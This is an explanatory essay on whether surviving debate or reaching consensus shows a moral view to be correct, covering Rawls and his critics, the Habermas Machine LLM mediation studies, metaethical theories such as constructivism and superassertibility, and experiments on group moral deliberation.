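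He admits that silence isn't always possible. Someone may insist that a whole people's salvation depends on imposing the right religion, even if doing so causes civil war. A defender of the constitution then has to say that this is false.

Joseph Raz objected in 1990 that a theory of justice can't avoid claiming to be true. To recommend principles as principles of justice is to say that they are just. Adopting them because they bring stability and unity assumes that stability and unity are worth having under those principles. They aren't always worth having, since a society could be stable and united in persecuting a few hermits. *Public Reason as a Basis of Political Culture in Liberal Democracies* summarises Raz as holding that such a theory needs a foundation in objective values.

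Rawls had already given part of a reply in the 1987 article, where he says that the agreed principles are moral ones, which people accept on moral grounds, so he isn't recommending stability above all else. He calls the principles reasonable and leaves the question of whether they are also true to religions and philosophies. *A Defense of Truth-Abstinence in Political Liberalism* concludes that this position survives Raz's criticism. Raz seems right that anyone who sincerely recommends toleration as just is committed to its being just. But a person can believe that toleration is just without using that belief as a premise when she argues with her neighbours.

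Jürgen Habermas (1995), in *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, instead accuses Rawls of blurring the difference between acceptance (whether people do agree to a principle) and acceptability (whether they have good reason to). If a consensus matters only because it keeps the peace, it shows that the principles are useful, not that they are correct. Citizens also have to find the principles convincing before any consensus can exist, so the consensus can't be what convinces them. Habermas doubts that toleration could have ended the wars of religion without good reasons for it that didn't depend on religion.

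Rawls replied by distinguishing three kinds of justification. First, people justify the principles using only political ideas, such as the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation. Then each citizen checks whether her own religion or philosophy also supports them. Finally, the fact that all reasonable citizens have found such support counts as a further reason for the principles. So agreement does add support, but only after people have accepted the principles on other grounds.

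Kędziora objects that citizens' private reasons may change what the principles mean. A Catholic and a follower of Mill could endorse the same two sentences about liberty and then find, when they discuss abortion, that they had agreed on little.

### Is the agreement evidence?

Ben can take the step that Rawls declined. One argument for doing so needs no assumptions about how people came to agree. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that the religious doctrine is true and a 30% chance that the liberal philosophy is true, and that they can't both be. If each implies toleration, he should be at least 60% confident in toleration, even though he thinks each doctrine is probably false. The dispute between the doctrines doesn't weaken this argument, because toleration is right whichever of them is true.

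Another argument treats the people as witnesses. Someone who reasons from scripture and someone who reasons from autonomy are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the three groups, independently of the others, is twice as likely to accept toleration if toleration is right as if it is wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that toleration is right by eight and raises Ben's confidence from 50% to 89%.

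Rawls's own history of toleration casts doubt on that independence. If two of the groups would have adjusted their doctrines to fit any arrangement that stopped the fighting, only the remaining group's support is evidence, so Ben should be 67% confident. He might still learn something from the groups that adjusted. Rawls says that before anyone had tried toleration, nobody could know that people with different religions could live together in reasonable harmony. When people discovered that this was possible, they had one less factual argument for persecution.

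The groups also share a culture. Rawls builds his principles from ideas he takes to be implicit in the public life of a democracy, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. People who grew up with those ideas would probably agree on principles built from them even if the ideas were mistaken. A truce doesn't count as an overlapping consensus, but an outsider may find it hard to tell the two apart, because groups that have made a bargain have good reason to say they believe in it.

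Vague wording is another possible explanation. Ruth and Carl could both endorse "Farmers should respect their animals", but Ruth would take it to forbid killing the hen and Carl wouldn't. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by asking a varied set of raters whether a policy permits each of a list of cases. If every rater gives a definite answer and a share p of them say that it does, the policy's score on that case is

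4p(1 − p)

The score is 0 if the raters all agree, 0.36 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. The policy's overall score is the average across the cases.

Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not have broader support, contrary to what they expected. They scored statements from two large public discussions, using LLMs to play the raters. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is some reason not to attribute every consensus to vague wording, though negotiators who are vague on purpose may be better at winning agreement that way. Ben could check whether a particular consensus depends on vague wording by asking its members about hard cases.

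The definition of "reasonable" causes more trouble. If people must accept freedom of conscience to count as reasonable, then all reasonable people will accept it, whether or not it is right. Their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1, like a poll on the farming claim that leaves out everybody who eats meat. Rawls could fairly answer that he was looking for terms on which people could live together, but Ben is treating agreement as evidence that a view is correct. In his earlier calculation, part of the other 40% was the chance that some intolerant doctrine is true, and calling that doctrine unreasonable doesn't reduce that chance.

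There is little agreement to weigh on the farming claim. Rawls's principles set terms between citizens, so they don't cover hens. People with very different starting points condemn pointless cruelty to animals, and even some who deny that animals have moral status may join them, but there is no similar agreement about killing animals painlessly.

### Machines that draft common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) published experiments with the Habermas Machine, an LLM system that looks for common ground directly. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the UK, and covered topics including immigration, climate change and universal childcare.

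Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to each other.

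People preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards, but not when people only read each other's opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that the first statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave those opinions more weight than that.

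On some topics, opinions in separate groups moved in the same direction. The groups had no contact with each other, so they may have been responding to the better arguments. They may also have been responding to a slant in the machine that wrote the statements for all of them, though the researchers looked for a link between bias in the statements and changes in people's opinions and found none. Everyone involved lived in the same country, so a shared culture could also explain the movement.

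An endorsement rate measures how many people say they agree with a statement, and the 56% measures only how often they preferred one statement to another. Neither measures whether the statement is correct. The machine also searches for wording that people will endorse, so a high rate is partly a sign that the search worked. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of pleasing all five members of a group, whether or not it is true. If the machine writes 32 drafts and their chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will please all five.

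The original system also did not fact-check people's opinions, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that free-range hens die of old age, the system would give them a fair summary of that belief. One criticism, published in Communications of the ACM, is that optimising statements for agreement removes the friction through which people come to understand each other's values.

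Later work has mostly tried to make the process fairer or larger. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence and let them avoid the statements they dislike most, even when the number of possible statements is infinite. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements ten at a time. They warn that seeking endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. People may also be unwilling to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, though they hadn't seen what such a system could produce.

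### Choosing values for AI systems

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind who worked on the 2026 paper with Tessler, had applied Rawls's idea to AI in 2020. He argued that people who build AI systems don't need to discover the true moral theory. They need fair principles that people with very different beliefs could endorse on reflection, and an overlapping consensus is one way to find some. His main candidate was human rights, which people in many religious and philosophical traditions support for reasons of their own. (He also considered asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and combining their views by voting.)

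The proposal has much the same appeal as Rawls's. A company whose system talks to Catholics, Muslims and atheists would struggle to justify giving it the moral theory its own staff happen to prefer. But principles chosen this way can only be as good as the agreement behind them. If European governments in 1700 had given such a system the values they all accepted, it probably wouldn't have objected to the slave trade. Today's agreement on human rights is far better, but it gives a system very little help in answering Ruth's question about the hen.

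## Whether surviving criticism can make a moral view correct

Rawls left citizens to decide for themselves whether the principles they share are true. Other philosophers have proposed that the right kind of agreement makes a moral principle true. If they are right, Ben is slightly mistaken to treat the farming claim's survival as evidence of whether it is correct, because surviving the right kind of debate may be all it means for a claim to be correct.

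### Evidence of correctness, or correctness itself

Winning a chess tournament makes someone the champion. The champion is probably also the best player there, but winning is only evidence of that, because a better player may have been ill.

Surviving criticism could be related to moral correctness in either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes how the philosopher Christine Korsgaard draws the contrast. On what she calls substantive realism, moral truths exist independently of our procedures for answering moral questions, and good procedures track them. On procedural realism, moral questions have answers "because there are correct procedures for arriving at them". (Despite its name, procedural realism is a kind of constructivism.)

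The serious proposal is that a correct moral view is one that would survive an ideal debate, for example one in which everyone knows all the relevant facts and nobody is tired, bullied or bribed. Hardly anyone thinks that surviving an actual debate makes a view correct. If it did, the farming claim would be correct whenever Ruth judged it and incorrect whenever Carl did.

### If correctness doesn't depend on debate

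According to moral realism, whether the farming claim is correct does not depend on the outcome of any debate. Surviving debate is then evidence that the claim is correct only if critics and judges can somehow detect moral facts.

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, points out that realism also implies a fault on one side of a dispute like Ruth and Carl's. If two photographs of the same scene are incompatible, something was wrong with one of the cameras or with how it was used. Similarly, if moral judgments represent independent facts, either Ruth or Carl must have reasoned badly or have some defect that hides the answer. Wright mentions the moral status of animals as a dispute that may not involve such a fault. A realist can reply that these faults are hard to see, because Ruth could be sentimental, or Carl callous, without knowing it.

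Wright also thinks realists should be able to say what moral facts explain besides moral beliefs. Ice on a pond explains why people believe the pond is frozen, and it also explains why a walker slips and the goldfish stay near the bottom. It is hard to think of anything that the wrongness of killing a hen explains unless someone first notices that it is wrong.

Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, agree with realists that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, but think there are no such facts. On their view, surviving debate can't be evidence that the farming claim is true. An error theorist might still say that some false moral claims are more acceptable than others by a different standard, such as usefulness. Wright asks why we shouldn't then call a moral claim true if it meets that standard.

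Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes. On this view, Ruth's claim that killing the hen is wrong expresses her disapproval, and a debate can show whether she still disapproves after hearing the objections. She can also call her claim true. *Moral Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that expressivists can use a deflationary conception of truth, on which calling a claim true is just a way of endorsing it and doesn't imply that the claim accurately represents a moral reality.

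Debates rely on valid arguments, and expressivists have difficulty explaining what makes a moral argument valid. Suppose someone accepts that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then helping a thief is wrong, but denies that helping a thief is wrong. On one account by the expressivist Simon Blackburn, she merely lacks an attitude that she would approve of having. Wright objects that her mistake is much worse, because she is being irrational. Expressivists have offered other accounts, and they need one that works if the organ-farm reply is to show that someone's moral views are inconsistent.

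### If correctness depends on what people would accept

Constructivists disagree about whose acceptance determines what is morally true, and about how those people should decide. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If the farming claim survived debate, that would be evidence that nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it.

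Sharon Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, starts from each person's own values and argues that describing constructivism in terms of a procedure is inadequate. She says that the truth of a normative claim consists in its "being entailed from within the practical point of view" (quoted in Schwartz and Velasco 2019). This is the point of view of anyone who takes some things to be good, bad or required. If someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and only a plane would get her there in time, she has a reason to take the plane even if she doesn't know this. A debate could similarly show Carl that his own values, together with facts about hens, count against killing them.

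Jürgen Habermas (1998, in *Communicative Ethics*) holds that a norm is valid when everyone it affects could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if everyone followed it. They must accept it because the reasons convince them, not as part of a bargain. Habermas thinks agreement on a moral norm helps to make the norm valid, whereas agreement in science, such as agreement that a bridge is safe, only indicates that the claim is true.

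Ideal-observer theories replace the group with a single imaginary observer and hold that an act is right because this observer would approve of it. Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952. According to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or imagine everything, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Surviving a debate is evidence that such an observer would approve.

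### Superassertibility

Crispin Wright's proposal makes surviving scrutiny central to moral truth without requiring a particular panel or judge. He calls a statement superassertible if some body of information justifies it and no addition to that information, or improvement of it, would remove the justification. C. S. Peirce had suggested that truth is what people would be justified in believing at the end of inquiry, with all the relevant information in, but Wright's definition doesn't require inquiry to have an end.

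Ruth may have had good reasons when she first thought that farming any animal was wrong, but she gave up that view after thinking about mussels. If she was right to give it up, the view was justified for a while but was never superassertible.

Wright thinks that what truth consists in varies from one subject to another. He compares truth to identity, which depends on different things for different kinds of object. Two lines have the same direction if they are parallel, but that test can't tell us whether two people are the same person. In geology, truth may consist in representing rocks accurately. But it makes little sense to call a joke funny if no human being could ever find it so, and many people would say much the same about moral qualities that no careful person could recognise. Wright thinks that in areas like these, truth can consist in superassertibility.

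In *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Wright (1994) replies to Timothy Williamson's objection that superassertibility can serve as truth in only the most limited areas. Ethics may be a difficult case because moral claims often depend on other facts. Suppose that farming trout is wrong if trout feel pain, and that trout do feel pain but nobody could ever find out that they do. It seems natural to say that farming trout is wrong, even though nobody would ever have sufficient reason to think so.

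Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many tests can give a wrong result even in ideal conditions. These errors accumulate if the scrutiny never ends. If each round has a 1% chance of wrongly removing the justification for a true statement, the statement has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. If statements were allowed to recover from such failures, surviving every round would no longer be what makes a statement true.

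### An actual debate is still only evidence

Suppose a moral view is correct if and only if it would survive an ideal debate. Surviving a real debate still wouldn't guarantee that the view is correct, because real debates end at some point, critics overlook things, and judges have opinions of their own.

A view can therefore survive an actual debate and still be incorrect. For example, a judge might approve of a free-range egg farm because nobody mentioned that the hatchery supplying its hens kills the male chicks. In an ideal debate, someone would have mentioned it.

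So even if surviving an ideal debate is what makes the farming claim correct, surviving an actual debate is only evidence that it would survive an ideal one. Ben still needs a likelihood ratio, and a realist who estimated the same survival rates would get the same result.

Constructivism may still give Ben a reason to expect debate to separate correct views from incorrect ones more reliably. A realist has to explain why arguing should bring anyone closer to facts that don't depend on argument. For a constructivist, each missing fact or excluded critic that the organisers add makes the debate more like the one that determines which view is correct. Suppose Ben thinks constructivism and realism are equally likely. If constructivism is true, he expects correct views to survive with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.3. If realism is true, he expects both to survive with probability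 0.6, because he doubts that anyone can detect moral facts. If the farming claim survives, his confidence in it should rise from 50% to about 63%, compared with 75% if he were sure of constructivism.

A nearly ideal debate can still reach the wrong verdict. A judge might know every relevant fact about an egg farm except what happens to the male chicks, and learning that fact might change her mind.

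Supporters of these theories accept that we can be wrong about what an ideal procedure would favour. Habermas says that a claim may not be true, however well someone has justified it. Anyone who asserts it takes on an obligation to defend it against all future objections, which no debate so far can have included. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that people can often predict what an ideal observer would approve of without being able to see things as the observer does, just as they can predict how a bat will behave without using echolocation. He recommends learning the relevant facts and talking to other people, who may notice biases we can't see in ourselves. He thinks this makes us reliable in ordinary cases but not infallible. Whether it makes us reliable about the hen is less clear, since well-informed and kind people disagree about her.

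If constructivism is true, being able to answer objections may also matter for moral knowledge. Dular (2017), in *Knowing Better, Reasoning Together*, argues that on the best constructivist account, a person has moral knowledge only if she can respond to the objections that relevant other people would raise. The farmhand who can't define suffering might then correctly believe that keeping pigs in crates is wrong without knowing that it is. Whether the view is correct would still depend on the ideal procedure.

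### Which ideal?

People can disagree about what an ideal debate would be like. One organiser takes the judges to a farm so that they can picture the hen's life and death vividly, while another keeps them away so that they will stay calm. Both vividness and calm seem desirable, but the judges may side with Ruth if they visit the farm and with Carl if they don't.

The judges might still differ even if they had all the facts, because their verdicts may depend on the order in which they learn things. A judge who starts with the organ-farm argument may come to see the hen as a victim and interpret everything else accordingly, even if she eventually hears the same arguments as the other judges. And a judge who knew every fact would have a mind so unlike Ruth's that Ruth might wonder why its approval should matter to her.

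Ruth could choose the procedure by her present standards, but those may be confused or mistaken. She could instead choose the one she would favour after going through an ideal procedure, but then she has to know which procedure is ideal. It isn't enough that the people taking part in a procedure would endorse it, since a panel of ranchers might say that ranchers are the best judges of farming, and a panel of animal-shelter volunteers might say the same of volunteers.

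The constructivist can reply that many reasonable procedures may agree. If "It is wrong to torture children for fun" survives under all of them, we don't need to know which is best. If the farming claim survives under some and fails under others, perhaps it is neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect, much as some people are neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall. This position is coherent, but accepting it means giving up the hope that every moral question has an answer. Someone also has to decide which procedures count as reasonable.

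Street's version can leave questions unanswered even for a single person. When someone's judgments conflict, Street gives priority to the one that person holds more deeply. For example, a woman who wants chili but is allergic to the nuts in it has more reason to protect her health. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges that she ought to have soup rather than salad and also that she ought to have salad rather than soup, and holds both judgments equally weakly. On Street's view, such directly conflicting judgments aren't genuine judgments, so this person seems to have no reason to eat either dish, which is hard to believe because both are nutritious.

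### Moral premises in the specification

An ideal procedure may give a moral answer only because someone put a moral assumption into it. To avoid this, Firth limits his ideal observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts. If the observer also knew which acts were right, defining a right act as one the observer approves of would be circular. But Firth also requires the observer to be disinterested, which may itself be a moral assumption, since some people think it is right to favour one's own family or species.

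Kawall suggests a virtuous observer but acknowledges that this needs an independent account of the virtues. Such an account might settle the dispute about the hen too soon. The observer will agree with Ruth if compassion includes caring about a painless death, but may agree with Carl if compassion is only about suffering.

A rule about who can take part can have the same effect. Habermas's community of argument is open to every "subject capable of speech and action" who has something relevant to contribute, which leaves out hens because they can't speak. Scanlon considers letting trustees object on behalf of animals, but giving a hen a trustee already assumes that we owe her a justification.

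Some constructivists try to do without moral assumptions. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must also value the capacity for rational choice, in themselves and in others, or be incoherent. Habermas starts from what people presuppose when they argue, which he calls "a rather meager basis". Both arguments begin from human reason or speech, so neither helps much with moral questions about animals such as hens.

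Street assumes even less and reaches fewer moral conclusions. According to Walden, she denies that any substantive moral conclusions follow merely from making value judgments, so they have to come from each person's own values. Schwartz and Velasco argue that even a claim like "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" doesn't follow from either Ann's own point of view or that of a generic agent.

A constructivist may accept starting with some moral assumptions. For example, people who already agree that everyone's interests matter equally can use a procedure to work out what that implies. The procedure makes the farming claim correct only given that assumption, which needs some other support.

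### Does a view survive because it is right?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can similarly ask whether the claim "It is wrong to torture children for fun" survives criticism because it is correct, or is correct because it would survive criticism.

The first answer seems more natural. Ideal judges would condemn torture because of what it does to the child. If that is a good enough reason to condemn it, the torture was wrong before anyone judged it. If the judges had no good reason, their verdict would be arbitrary, and it is hard to see how an arbitrary verdict could make anything wrong.

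The constructivist can answer that the child's pain does make the torture wrong, and that constructivism explains why pain matters morally. In chess, a position is checkmate because the king is under attack and can't escape. The rules explain why a player in that position has lost, but they don't put the king in danger. Similarly, an ideal procedure might explain why pain counts against an act without causing the pain.

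Critics will say that the rules of chess could have been different, and ask whether torture would be right if the procedure approved of it. Korsgaard denies that a correct procedure could approve of torture, because she thinks the requirement to value other people comes from rational agency itself. Street's view seems to imply that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people would have reason to torture them. Many philosophers think this shows her view is mistaken.

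Korsgaard also objects to realism. If it is simply a fact that deceiving people is wrong, she asks, how does knowing this fact give anyone a reason not to deceive? A realist may reply that knowing an act is wrong is the same as knowing of a reason against it, but Korsgaard thinks this assumes what the realist needs to explain.

The Euthyphro objection seems strongest against theories on which the judges' approval makes a moral view correct, whatever their reasons. It is weaker against Habermas, who requires the participants to convince one another with reasons. Even so, it is hard to believe that the child's pain needs anyone's agreement, however ideal, before it counts against the torture.

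### If both sides survive forever

Suppose people like Ruth never stop believing the farming claim and people like Carl never stop believing it is false, even though each side hears every objection the other can think of.

| Position | What surviving an actual debate is evidence of | If the claim and its denial both survive forever |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | A moral fact, if people can detect such facts | One of them is correct, but perhaps nobody will ever know which |
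| Scanlon's constructivism | That nobody could reasonably reject the principle | One side may be rejecting a principle unreasonably |
| Street's constructivism | What the judge's own values imply | The claim may be correct for Ruth and its denial for Carl |
| Habermas's discourse ethics | That everyone concerned could accept the norm | Neither side has a norm that everyone accepts |
| Ideal-observer theory | That the observer would approve | The observer's reaction decides, if all such observers would react alike |
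| Superassertibility | That no further scrutiny would remove the justification | At most one of them is superassertible |
| Expressivism | That an attitude can withstand criticism | The two attitudes conflict permanently |
| Error theory | Nothing that would make the view true | The claim is false, because nothing is wrong |

The claim that farming is wrong and its denial can't both be superassertible by the same standards. If one body of information permanently justified the claim and another permanently justified its denial, the two together would justify a contradiction. So if both sides survive forever, at least one of them, and perhaps both, accepts something it lacks lasting justification for. It would be too hasty to conclude that neither is true, because if it isn't true that farming is wrong, then farming isn't wrong, which is what the denial says. It might be better not to call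 either of them true.

Wright allows that the standards might differ between cultures. The claim could then be superassertible by the standards of Ruth's culture and its denial by those of Carl's. Street's version has a similar result for individuals. But if Ruth means only that killing the hen is wrong by her standards, and Carl only that it isn't wrong by his, they aren't contradicting each other, though they seem to be. G. E. Moore made this objection to relativism in 1912.

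*Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb* (Wright, 2006) discusses disagreements of taste, such as whether stewed rhubarb is delicious, in which nobody seems to be wrong. Someone who likes rhubarb can easily accept that others don't. Ruth doesn't think of killing the hen that way, since she wants Carl to stop.

Permanent disagreement would also leave Habermas's test without a clear result. Carl wouldn't agree to a rule against raising animals for food, and Ruth wouldn't agree to a rule permitting it. People would still have to decide whether to allow such farms. They could vote or compromise, but that wouldn't show that the law they chose was morally right.

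Giving up moral realism doesn't require Ruth to become more tolerant. In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright argues that someone who rejects realism can still criticise an opponent for a moral failing, even if the opponent hasn't overlooked any fact. So Ruth can call Carl callous, but Carl can equally call her sentimental, and each will be judging the other by the standards they disagree about.

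## Debates on moral questions among people and AI models

If Ruth and Carl argued about the hen, their views might move closer together or further apart, or they might agree just to end the argument. Psychologists have studied many discussions like this between people, and more recently researchers have set up similar ones between LLMs. The researchers have no independent way to check which moral verdicts are correct, so these experiments can show how discussion changes verdicts but not directly whether it improves them.

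### Answers that someone can demonstrate

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed the problems that groups work on along a scale, from intellective problems, such as equations, which have an answer that someone can show to be correct, to judgmental problems, such as picking the winner of a beauty contest, which have no such answer. He called the difference demonstrability. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* describes demonstrability as what a group needs to choose the correct answer if at least one member prefers it. For an equation, the members need to accept the same rules of algebra, have enough information, and be able to follow the solution when somebody explains it.

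Discussion can achieve much more when people can demonstrate that an answer is correct. Suppose three people each have a 40% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another. If anyone who solves it can convince the other two, the group has a 78% chance of getting it right. If the group is right only when at least two members solve it on their own, its chance is 35%, lower than that of one person working alone.

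Real groups can fall short of the ideal even on problems with a right answer. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately on problems that required finding a rule. The groups found the correct rule about as well as the second-best of the four individuals, and they avoided implausible rules as well as the best. This fits the modest view that criticism is better at removing bad answers than at picking out the correct one.

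In *Making Moral Decisions and Judgments Together*, Anita Keshmirian and Sofia Bonicalzi argue that moral questions fall between the two ends of Laughlin's scale. Experiments suggest that people treat some moral claims as objective and others as matters of opinion. They are more likely to call a claim objective when it condemns a wrong than when it praises a good deed, and more likely when most people already agree with it. A group could use a moral theory such as utilitarianism as its shared rules, much as it would use algebra for a math problem, but people don't agree on which theory to use.

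This suggests that in a debate about farming, one well-informed member can convince the others of facts such as how young the hens are when they die. But Ruth cannot show Carl anything about the hen itself that he must accept. A group that includes both of them will probably go with the majority, compromise, or give up. A moral realist can add that Ruth might still be right.

Some early experiments seemed to show that groups are better than individuals at moral reasoning, but they relied on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's ranking of moral reasoning in stages of development. Keshmirian and Bonicalzi report that students reasoned at a higher stage in group discussions of dilemmas such as whether to steal a drug to save someone's life. Calling one stage higher than another assumes a view about what good moral reasoning is, so someone who rejected Kohlberg's ranking could accept all the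 data and still deny that the students had improved.

### Moving to the extremes or to the middle

Group polarization is the tendency of a group to become more extreme in the direction it already leaned. For example, five people who mildly disapprove of farming might strongly disapprove after discussing it for an hour. People also call a group "polarized" when it splits into opposing camps, which is a different result.

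According to *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying*, 15 people in New Zealand spent four days hearing experts on both sides and discussing whether the law should allow assisted dying. They didn't reach agreement, and their views became firmer. Some who had been uncertain or in favour ended up strongly opposed, while others who had been uncertain or moderately in favour ended up strongly in favour. Jurors moved in opposite directions after hearing the same evidence, so they can't all have moved towards the right answer.

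Discussion can also make people more moderate. *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion* notes that in Deliberative Polling, a form of public consultation, a group's average opinion often becomes more moderate when participants consider a range of perspectives.

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, found both effects in one experiment with 3,870 people in live audiences in two countries. Each person heard four scenarios, one of them about abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and rated how acceptable the action was from 0 to 10. Depending on the scenario, between 34% and 56% chose 0 or 10. Participants then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a shared rating or record that they couldn't. Finally, each person gave a new individual rating.

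The group's average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and more moderate in 42.5%. The shifts towards moderation were somewhat larger, averaging 1.5 points compared with 1.1.

Groups were more likely to agree if the people with the highest and lowest ratings were unsure and the person in between was confident. Navajas and colleagues call these confident moderates "confident grays". The person in the middle also had the most influence on the shared rating, which can make a group more extreme because that person isn't always a moderate. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the middle rating is 9.

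Suppose Ruth rates killing the hen at 0 and Carl rates it at 10. If they join someone who is confidently at 5, they may well agree on a number near 5. If they join someone at 9, any agreement is likely to be higher. Ruth and Carl could make exactly the same arguments both times, so the agreed rating may depend heavily on the third person, and Ben would learn less about the hen from it. But the researchers didn't choose who would be confident, and people who are sure of a moderate view may have thought harder about the question. If so, their influence could be a good thing.

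In *The Dark Side of Morality*, Arvan argues that treating moral truth as something to discover helps to polarize people, and that people create moral truths by negotiating compromises. If so, a compromise between Ruth and Carl could help to settle what is right as well as end the argument. Arvan presumably has in mind a larger negotiation than a two-minute conversation between three strangers, but the result of a larger one would also depend on who took part.

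### Agreeing without being convinced

People seem to underestimate how often they will agree. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, had pairs of people try to agree on how right or wrong something was. The pairs agreed more often than other participants expected when imagining the same conversations.

It is less clear whether people who reach agreement in a group have changed their minds. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, people at one extreme moved towards the other in their final private ratings, but only if their group had reached agreement. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* also reports that group members' private ratings were closer together after discussion than before.

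In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) gave participants dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit more people, for instance by sacrificing one person to save several. Participants judged each dilemma alone, then in a group of four or five, then alone again. The groups were more willing to accept these actions than their members had been beforehand, but when members judged alone again, they were less accepting than their groups had been. The paper's highlights, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), attribute this to conformity, with people agreeing to verdicts they did not necessarily believe.

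If a group accepts the farming claim after a debate, the claim has survived in one sense, but perhaps few members believe it. Ben could find out by asking each of them privately.

Researchers disagree about why groups accept more harm. Keshmirian and colleagues found that people felt less stressed after judging dilemmas in a group, and suggest that being in a group made the harmful choice less upsetting. In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025), Rokosz, Białek and colleagues used a model to test whether groups care more about consequences, care less about moral rules, or are less reluctant to act. The model relies on dilemmas that vary in whether an action has good or bad consequences and whether it breaks or follows a rule. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but cared about rules just as much and were just as reluctant to act.

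A utilitarian could welcome that result as a sign that groups think more clearly. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five would say that groups are more easily tempted, and the data are compatible with both interpretations. Groups don't always become more utilitarian, either. Keshmirian and Bonicalzi describe an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda in which, after a short discussion, people chose less utilitarian ways to divide limited resources that did more for the worst-off.

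### Philosophers and the order of cases

The experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though the order did not change the facts of any dilemma. Some of the dilemmas involved a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person, or pushes a man into its path.

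The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the principle that intending a death is worse than merely foreseeing it. Ruth relied on this principle when she thought about the mice, and she might have ended up with a different one if she had thought of her examples in a different order.

In a later experiment, they found that neither reflection nor expertise helped. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. They also asked the philosophers whether they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

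These results undermine the idea that a panel of philosophers would be immune to an order effect that misleads everybody else. They don't show that philosophers' moral judgments are mostly accidental, because an average can shift even if most people would give the same verdict in either order.

### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

Besides order and company, people's reluctance to admit a mistake can affect a debate. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, study this by extending Gregor Betz's model, in which each valid argument rules out some combination of beliefs. The payoff to each debater is

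u = w × v − d

Here v is the number of true beliefs the debater has at the end, d is the number of times she changed her mind, and w is how much she values the truth. Suppose Ruth can finish with one true belief without changing her mind, or with two after changing it four times. If w is 3, not changing her mind is worth 3 and changing it is worth 2, so she would prefer not to have the debate. If w is 5, not changing her mind is worth 5 and changing it is worth 6.

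Handfield and colleagues compare 16 ways of arguing, plus the option of refusing to debate. One of the boldest is to argue from premises you accept to a conclusion you reject, which refutes your own position. Ruth would be doing this if she pointed out that her principle about killing seemed to forbid bread. A more cautious debater argues from what she believes to something her opponent believes. She then has to change her mind only if she and her opponent disagree about the conclusion.

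When neither debater cares much about the truth, both refuse to debate, and on average half their beliefs are true. When both care a great deal and the debate is likely to be short, both argue boldly. In much of the range between these cases, one argues boldly while the other argues cautiously and leaves most of the risk to her partner. Both would learn more if they were equally bold.

Caring more about the truth can also make the group less accurate. In a narrow range of cases, neither debater has a single best way to argue, so each chooses at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. This is stable only if neither can gain by favouring one option. The more Ruth wants the truth, the more often Carl has to argue in ways that keep it from her, or she would no longer be indifferent between her options.

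If debaters sometimes accept an invalid argument, they may rule out the truth, and later arguments can then move them further from it. In a long debate, a stalemate may be better than continuing.

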